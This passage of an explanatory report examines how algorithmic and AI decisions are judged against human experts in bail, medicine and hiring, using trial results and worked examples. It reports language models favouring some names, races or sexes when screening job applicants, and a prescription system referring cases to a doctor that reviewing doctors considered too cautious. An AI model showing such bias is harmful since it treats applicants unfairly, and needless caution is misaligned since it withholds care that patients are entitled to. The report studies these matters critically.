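This example uses five invented defendants. The outcome is 1 if a defendant misses a court date and 0 otherwise, so anyone in jail gets 0. Judges release two thirds of the defendants with no earlier missed date and half of those with one. The new policy releases everyone in the first group and jails everyone in the second.

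| Defendant | Earlier missed date | Judge's decision | Propensity e | New policy | Outcome y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Release | 2/3 | Release | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ben | No | Release | 2/3 | Release | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | No | Jail | 1/3 | Release | 0 | 0 (they disagree) |
| Dora | Yes | Release | 1/2 | Jail | 1 | 0 (they disagree) |
| Ed | Yes | Jail | 1/2 | Jail | 0 | 0 |

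The new policy would lead to an estimated 1.5/5 = 0.30 missed court dates per defendant. Ann counts one and a half times because she and Ben stand in for Carl, whom the new policy would also release. The judges' rate was 2/5 = 0.40. Both policies jail two people, so the new one looks better.

That substitution fails if the judge knew something about Carl that the file doesn't show. Suppose Carl announced in court that he was leaving the state. He would certainly have missed his court date, so the new policy's true figure is 0.40, no better than the judges'. But if the judge jailed him for his scruffy clothes and he would have come back, the true figure is 0.20 and the estimate is too high. A million more cases with the same information missing wouldn't correct either error.

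The method also fails when judges never take one of the actions. Suppose the example had a sixth defendant, Finn, whom the police arrested for murder. If judges never release murder suspects, the data include no released defendant comparable to him. Finn adds 0 to the estimate for a policy that releases him, because the judge jailed him, and 0 to the estimate for a policy that jails him, because his outcome is 0. Both policies get an estimate of 1.5/6 = 0.25, so releasing a murder suspect appears exactly as safe as jailing him. If judges release 2% of such defendants, the formula technically works, but each released person counts 50 times, so a single missed court date can change the estimate a lot.

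De-Arteaga and colleagues give a real example from New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder, or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order, may be ineligible for release. They suggest that where experts nearly always make the same choice, researchers should treat that choice as correct and train the model on it. This keeps the model from making unfounded guesses about kinds of cases missing from its training data. But it also makes the experts right by definition in those cases, so researchers can't use it to show that a machine would have decided them better, and the model will copy any prejudice the experts share.

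### Bounds on the missing outcomes

In the original five cases, Carl's behaviour is the only unknown. The new policy's figure is 0.20 if he would have returned to court and 0.40 if not. The judges' figure was 0.40, so the new policy did at least as well on these five people either way. A comparison can therefore have a clear answer even when some outcomes are never observed.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their New York result in a similar way, by assuming that every defendant the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. This lowered the reduction in missed court dates from 24.7% to about 14%, and the possible reduction in jailing from 42% to about 19%. The algorithm still did better than the judges, so the judges' private knowledge is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

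Researchers have tried to use differences between judges to recover the missing outcomes exactly. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants with similar records, and 12 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 out of 100 similar defendants, and 8 miss court. The lenient judge's ten extra releases led to four extra missed dates, so the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release have a risk of about 40%. Across all 100 of the lenient judge's defendants, at most 22 could have missed court, counting the 12 who did and the 10 in jail, so the 40% can't be applied to everyone with the same record.

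The shortcut is valid only if, among people with the same record, the effect of the choice of judge on a person's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*). This is unlikely if judges have any skill, because they will mostly agree to release the safest people and disagree about the riskier ones. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong and derive the narrowest range that the data support without it. In the example, the range for the risk is 12% to 22%.

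Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend the idea of bounds to fairness in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They describe an algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups, such as two races, and by the gap between the groups in how often people receive a particular decision. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm improves one of these three numbers without worsening another. When outcomes are missing, nobody knows exactly where the frontier is, because its position depends on what those outcomes would have been.

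Their paper gives a way to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on its frontier. If none would, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. If some set would, the records alone can't show that the current algorithm needs replacing. The method requires no assumption about how judges chose whom to release. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply it to real cases.

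The problem can get worse once an algorithm makes the decisions, because those decisions determine which outcomes later algorithms can be trained on. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simplified case in which all applicants look alike. Once a policy stops accepting people, it produces no new outcomes that could show it was too strict. Wei proves that the policy with the best long-run average always keeps some chance of accepting people, however poor the results so far. A bank could lend to a few doubtful applicants at random to keep learning, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing murder suspects at random.

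### Goals other than court attendance

A judge may care about more than whether a defendant returns to court. An algorithm can therefore beat judges on the outcome it predicts while doing worse on something else that matters to them, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. Even a missed court date is a rough proxy, since the defendant may have fled the state or missed a bus.

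They first reply that the gains extend to other crimes. In the New York simulation, the algorithm trained only to predict missed court dates also reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes cut them by 57.3% and still did better than the judges on court attendance. Concern about violent crime therefore doesn't explain the judges' choices.

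The researchers also tested whether the algorithm's gains depended on jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. These groups made up 88.9% of the people jailed under the judges and 90.1% under the unconstrained algorithm. When the researchers capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level, the algorithm kept almost all of its advantage. It could also reduce both the minority share of the jail population and the number of missed court dates.

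The replies are weaker on the harm jail does to the defendant. Suppose one defendant has a 30% risk of missing court and supports three children, while another has a 28% risk and lives alone. The algorithm would jail the parent first. A judge who does the opposite accepts slightly more risk to avoid greater harm, and the simulation counts that as a mistake. Under the law, judges should consider family and work only as they affect risk, so a strict reading supports the algorithm, but some judges may give them weight for other reasons. The New York data don't include defendants' family or work circumstances.

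Kleinberg and colleagues look for evidence on such hidden goals in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the judges would have ignored the advice if they had already been making the best choices by their own standards. That doesn't quite follow, because judges can have other reasons to follow a score, such as protecting themselves if a case goes wrong. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them.

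Kleinberg and colleagues don't extend their claim to sentencing. Sentencing judges also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse, so predicting reoffending more accurately would not show that an algorithm chooses better sentences.

### Risk scores in real courtrooms

The simulation assumes that judges would follow the algorithm every time. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only pilots could establish the real effect. Several places have used simpler risk scores for years, with disappointing results.

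Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also went up a little. Kentucky did not see the large fall in jailing or the fall in crime that simulations suggest is possible.

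One possible explanation is that judges override good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. So some judges have useful private information, and a court that banned all overrides would lose it.

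A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results less favourable to the machine. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

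| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool a little more often after seeing its advice but required cash bail about as often as before. To check whether the decisions improved, the researchers counted a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then missed court or committed a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, but the coin toss lets the researchers measure how its frequency changes.

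Suppose a judge without advice gives 75 out of 100 defendants a signature bond, and 60 of them behave well. With advice, the judge gives one to 70 out of another 100, and 59 behave well. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. One fewer of those people got a signature bond with advice, so one more faced cash bail unnecessarily. The number who got a signature bond and misbehaved fell from 15 to 11. The total number of mistakes in each group is unknown, but it was three lower with advice.

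In the trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The tool alone appeared to do worse than the judge. Its error rate for missed court dates and new violent crime was significantly higher than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen its advice. This comparison can only produce bounds, because the tool never made the decisions. The bounds were narrow enough to be useful because the tool was usually harsher than the judge, and when it recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, the defendant's behaviour was on record. This happened in 195 of the 284 disagreements in the group without advice.

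The result doesn't contradict the one from New York as directly as it seems to. When both kinds of mistake count equally, recommending cash bail lowers the expected error rate only for defendants who are more likely than not to misbehave. A tool that recommends it for more than a third of defendants will do badly on that measure even if it ranks them well by risk. The New York comparison held the number of people in jail constant, so it tested only the ranking. It also used a more flexible algorithm than the Dane County tool. Cash bail also differs from jail, because some defendants pay and go home.

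Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too made more mistakes. This result was in their October 2024 draft, so the model is at least two years old and the finding is weak evidence about current ones. Researchers could test a newer model without another trial, because the method works for any policy whose choices they can compute from past case files, and the data from Dane County are public.

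## Medical decisions in test cases, clinics and prescriptions

A doctor's decision, like a judge's, is hard to check because nobody sees how the patient would have done under the treatment the doctor rejected. But medicine offers more ways to check a decision. Researchers can use old cases with a known diagnosis, ask other doctors for ratings, run laboratory tests, or randomly assign patients to different ways of deciding and count how many recover. They have tried all of these on language models. The models look far better when judged on written cases or by doctors who read the notes than when judged by patients' health.

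### Written cases with known diagnoses

Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models, in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
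| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft researchers described an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Each case opened with a short summary. A separate language model held the rest of the file and revealed a finding only when asked for it, so a doctor had to ask about recent travel to learn of it. MAI-DxO had a language model play a panel of doctors who proposed diagnoses and argued over which test to order next. The physicians in this earlier version had no reference materials and got about 20% of the hard cases right. Letting them look things up, as they would at work, may explain part of the rise to 36%.

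The result shows a large lead over generalists at naming a diagnosis, but not over specialists, whom a generalist would normally consult on a case like the journal's. The 47% is also unlikely to be the rate at which physicians get real emergencies right, since they worked from text and couldn't see a patient.

A set of hard cases also contains no healthy people, so it can't measure how often a system suspects a disease in people who don't have it. Suppose a system recognises a rare disease in 90% of the patients who have it and wrongly suspects it in 5% of those who don't. If every patient in the test has the disease, the system scores 90%. In a clinic where one in 1,000 patients with the same symptoms has it, the system would suspect it in about 51 of every 1,000, and about 50 of those would face needless worry and tests.

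Simulated patients are also easier to question than real ones, who forget when their pain started or leave out herbal medicines they are taking. The test ends with a diagnosis, but a doctor must also choose a treatment that the patient can afford and will keep taking.

### Kenya's clinics, rated by experts

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and no medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read what the officer types into the medical record. It suggests diagnoses and treatments and shows a green, yellow or red alert depending on how serious any suspected mistake is.

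A 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics, where some officers had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. In a survey, every clinician who had the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

Those are opinions about care, so to find out whether patients got better, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an almost identical tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. If they had assigned each patient separately, officers would have switched between the two all day, and would still have remembered the tool's earlier advice when treating patients without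 it. Assigning patients in groups, here by officer, is called cluster randomisation.

The trial therefore compared officers working alone with officers who had access to AI Consult. Officers were free to ignore the tool, so the trial did not directly test how the model would perform alone. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347.

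| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

An expert panel reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool, and its ratings again favoured the tool. The odds of approval were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan when the officer had used it.

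### A difference that changes direction

After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The unadjusted failure rates in the table are slightly higher with the tool.

The likely reason is that the tool's patients were unevenly spread. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 with and 585 without. Here is how that can mislead, using two invented clinics:

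| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic but looks worse overall, because more of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. Assigning 103 officers at random leaves more imbalance of this kind than assigning thousands of patients individually would.

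The trial's adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

### How many patients a trial needs

Failures were so rare that the trial had little chance of confirming a small benefit. Let p be the failure rate, d the difference that researchers want to detect, and n the number of patients in each arm of the trial. The standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n, and rounding 2 × 2.8² up to 16, gives

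n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

With a failure rate of 2%, reliably detecting a difference of half a percentage point requires 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 12,500 patients per arm. The trial had about 4,700 per arm, so it could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.8 points or more, from 2% to 1.2% or lower.

Clustering raises the requirement further, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. The 91 patients an average officer sees here therefore provide less information than 91 patients of different officers would. To correct for this, researchers must multiply the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ were only 0.01, the factor would be 1.9, and the requirement would rise from 12,500 patients to nearly 24,000.

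Deaths and hospital stays affected about 0.35% of patients. To detect a 25% reduction in them, a trial would need about 73,000 patients per arm, even without clustering. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting effects on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending the trial.

### Why better ratings didn't show up in patients' health

The two Penda studies conflict less than they appear to. If failures fell in proportion to errors, 15% fewer errors would reduce the failure rate from 2% to 1.7%, and a trial would need about 35,000 patients per arm to detect that difference. The Penda trial would therefore probably have missed the benefit even if the experts' ratings predicted patients' health very well.

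Many patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up without treatment. Better reasoning does little for patients with such conditions. If that is the explanation, the tool might do more good where patients are sicker. It might also do more at clinics with lower standards, since Penda already audits its officers regularly.

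The ratings may partly measure how well officers write, because the tool comments on the notes and the experts judged the care from those notes. Where the researchers could check specific actions, they mostly found no improvement. Among feverish patients, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. These comparisons are small (315 patients for antibiotics), so a real improvement is still possible.

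Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but officers followed it fully in 20% and partly in 57%.

Failures were too rare for the trial to settle whether the tool helps. A small benefit fits the results best, since the adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Two weeks was also too short to see any benefit from better care of diabetes or high blood pressure. The tool may even pay for itself. It cost about $0.04 per patient, and an analysis the researchers added afterwards found spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower.

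### Nigeria, where the raters had met the patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested more directly whether a reader of notes can tell good care from bad. They worked at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
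3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them.
5. The physician saw the results and rated the health worker's two plans, without knowing which one the model had influenced.

Academic physicians who had never met the patients later rated the plans for 59 of them from the written notes. Nobody received treatment based on a health worker's plan, so the study can't show who would have recovered. But the same health worker wrote two plans for each patient, one before the advice and one after, so the comparison isn't affected by the differences between patients and clinics that complicated the Kenyan trial.

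The advice led health workers to revise their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and the tests they ordered for 33%. People disagree about whether these changes were improvements.

| Standard | Effect of the model's advice |
|---|---|
| Health workers' own opinion | Helped provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians reading notes (59 patients) | Share of plans with an error fell by 16 points, from 63% |
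| On-site physicians (same 59 patients) | Fell by 4 points, from 93%; could be chance |
| On-site physicians (450 patients) | Fell by 1 point, from 64%; could be chance |
| Laboratory tests | Fewer needless tests for malaria, more for the other two conditions, no clear rise in cases found |

The on-site physicians noticed some small improvements. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests they considered unhelpful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

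The academic physicians' ratings may differ because of patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's advice changed these patients' plans, and the academics expected more benefit from the changes than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Another possibility they raise is that the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them in the long run. The notes would be a good basis for judging care under the first explanation but not the second.

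The disagreement is also less certain than the table suggests. The two groups' estimates for errors differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 6.5 if the estimates are independent, so chance could explain the gap. The groups differ more clearly on which plan would do less harm, with the academics preferring the assisted plan by 25 points and the on-site physicians leaning towards the unassisted one by 7. The researchers also picked these 59 patients because the on-site physicians had either expected great harm from the first plan or rated the two plans very differently, so these patients don't represent the others.

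### What the laboratory added

Laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, show that the health workers ordered far too many malaria tests. They wanted one for 54% of patients, although only 2.6% had symptoms and a positive result. The model's advice lowered the share of patients with a needless malaria test by about 4 percentage points, but raised the share with a needless test for urinary tract infection by about 4 points and for anaemia by about 5. It barely changed how many cases the health workers missed.

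The tests found anaemia in about 10.9% of the patients checked for it, but health workers and on-site physicians both failed to order a test for nearly all of those cases. Health workers missed cases amounting to 10.0% of all patients checked without the advice and 9.8% with it, and the physicians missed 10.0%. A study that used the physicians' plans as its answer key would have counted those omissions as correct.

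The health workers didn't filter the advice well. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Nearly all of them liked the tool, which suggests that user satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice is good.

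Both trials ran between January and July 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current model might well give better advice. The problem with the ratings would remain, because a doctor who reads a note can't see what the health worker failed to write down.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

In Kenya and Nigeria a person always made the decision, but Utah has begun to let AI systems issue prescriptions themselves. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator can agree to suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time, to gather evidence on whether the rules should change.

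The first such system for prescriptions, from the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. It renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle, and the system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

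Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults in Utah can use it to get topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. The system uses photographs of the face and the patient's answers to choose from a list of approved treatments. The pilot runs until October 2027.

Doctors' review of the prescriptions decreases in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce has published similar stages for Legion Health, another company whose system renews prescriptions, and how often the system must agree with doctors to advance.

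| Review by a doctor | Doctronic (original agreement) | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement to advance | First 100 patients |
| After each prescription goes out | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement to advance | Second stage, covering 500 patients |
| Of a sample only | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

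The state later tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines now advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. It also removed two medicines from the list, including the heart drug flecainide.

Checking this many renewals is enough to catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones. By the rule of three, if 250 renewals contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83. If doctors later check a 5% sample, and one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, they will come across a dangerous one about once in every 20,000 renewals. Until then, the company would have to learn of mistakes from pharmacists, patients or hospitals.

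### Doctronic's first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, while doctors were still reviewing every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the rates, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Doctronic's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor didn't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
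| Pass to a doctor (280 requests) | 193 | 87 (thought it too cautious) |

The doctors therefore agreed with about 85% of all its decisions, and with 91% of its recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one found it so. A second doctor looked at a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the accepted renewals and objected to one in ten, both doctors would have approved only about 82% of the recommended renewals.

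The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Even the 97% would fall short of the threshold Legion has to meet. Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark.

There is even less evidence on patient outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, since most outcome measures were scheduled for later stages. Doctors were still approving every prescription renewal, so these results reflect the combination of system and doctor more than the system alone.

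### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check whether the dose, the side effects and the medicine itself are still acceptable. Without that check, a patient might stay on the wrong treatment for years.

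The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Officials also said that practising doctors had reviewed the plan beforehand, that the system asks about the things the board listed, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals.

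That reply covers only the first stage, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the doctor's review can be reduced. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to this move toward only occasional human review. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office and comments on new proposals.

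Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The state says its pilots don't affect the federal regulator's authority.

### What agreement with doctors can't show

The American College of Physicians (ACP) told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently. Agreement rates also can't establish that the system is better than doctors. An answer key made of experts' choices has the same limit. This limit can be calculated for a yes-or-no decision such as a renewal.

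Let g be the share of cases in which the machine and the doctor agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let r be the share of all cases in which they disagree and the machine is right. The doctor is then right in the remaining disagreements, a share of 1 − g − r. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cancel out:

machine's accuracy − doctor's accuracy = r − (1 − g − r) = 2r − (1 − g)

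Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At exactly 96%, the system could be anywhere from four percentage points less accurate than the clinicians to four points more accurate. These limits apply even though the system chooses among several treatments, so both could be wrong when they disagree. At 100% agreement, the system would be exactly as accurate as the clinicians and would repeat mistakes like the missed anaemia in Nigeria. A system that corrected doctors' mistakes in 3% of cases and matched their decisions in the rest would have 97% agreement and fail Legion's 98% threshold, unless the reviewing doctors recognised their mistakes.

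Reviewing doctors in Utah might defer to the machine, because they see its recommendation first. A doctor who tends to defer will also approve the machine's mistakes. To distinguish deference from independent agreement, the doctor would have to decide before seeing the recommendation.

Doctronic's application cites a study, by company staff and others, of 500 telehealth visits in which the system and the clinician chose the same main diagnosis 81% of the time. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the system's performance better in 36.1% of them. That result is closer to evidence of superiority than any agreement rate, but the application doesn't give the share of these cases in which the clinician did better, so readers can't tell which of the two did better more often.

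Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. Doctronic argues that many people stop taking their medicine because getting a renewal is too much trouble. For them the alternative to the AI system is no renewal, so a system slightly worse than a doctor could still improve their health. Utah could test this by giving a random half of eligible volunteers access to the system and leaving the rest to renew the usual way. If half of patients normally keep taking their medicine, detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,600 people in each group. But if one patient in 1,000 normally suffers serious harm, detecting a 50% increase in that rate would take about 64,000 people in each group.

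## Hiring, and one model deciding for many employers

A language model that misreads foreign diplomas affects every applicant who has one, at every employer that uses the model, while a recruiter who makes the same mistake affects only the applicants on their own list. Hiring shows this difference well because large employers receive thousands of similar applications, and several may assess the same person.

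### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI interviewer in real hiring with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

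In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a standard test, then decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tested AI as an interviewer, not whether it would choose better hires.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) |
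| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) |
| Stayed a month, out of those who started | 82% | 82% |

With the AI interviewer, applicants were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). In a survey, 61% of the firm's recruiters predicted that AI interviews would be worse.

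The last row of the table shows that people hired after AI interviews didn't stay longer once they had started, so the 17% gain came entirely from more people starting. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started were 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them, but the 6% figure is for everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

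Even so, the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse applicants. After AI interviews, 56% of offers led to a month's work, compared with 53% after human interviews. If recruiters had lowered their standards, the share should have been smaller after AI interviews.

One month's retention is a weak measure of a hire's quality. It shows that neither side ended the job quickly, which matters in an industry where a large share of workers leave every year. But a mediocre worker with no other options may stay longer than an excellent one who gets a better offer. The revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of hired workers didn't decline, which is reassuring but isn't an improvement. The study also can't show how rejected applicants would have done, which is the same selective labels problem as in bail.

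Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it interviewed more consistently. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The gap is partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement.

In the experiment, recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had only read or heard. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews. Some of the gain may therefore have come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI. A fourth group, with one recruiter interviewing and another judging, would have shown whether it did.

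The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 7% had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended theirs early because they didn't want to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. But 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by recruiters.

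### Names, order and wording

Other studies let the model judge the applicants. Most test for bias by changing one detail that shouldn't matter in an application. They have no data on how well anyone later did the job, so they can show that a model is unfair or inconsistent but not that it picks better workers than a recruiter would.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in a pair differed only in having a typically Black or a typically White name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. In an experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108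 large American companies, the corresponding gap among human recruiters was 1.6 points.

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

Results like these depend on the design of the test. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White names in 85% of cases. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes tests of six models that anyone can download. When a candidate's sex or race was stated outright, certain wording in the job advertisement lowered the scores of women and of candidates who weren't White. So a model could pass a test that uses names and still fail one that states sex or race directly.

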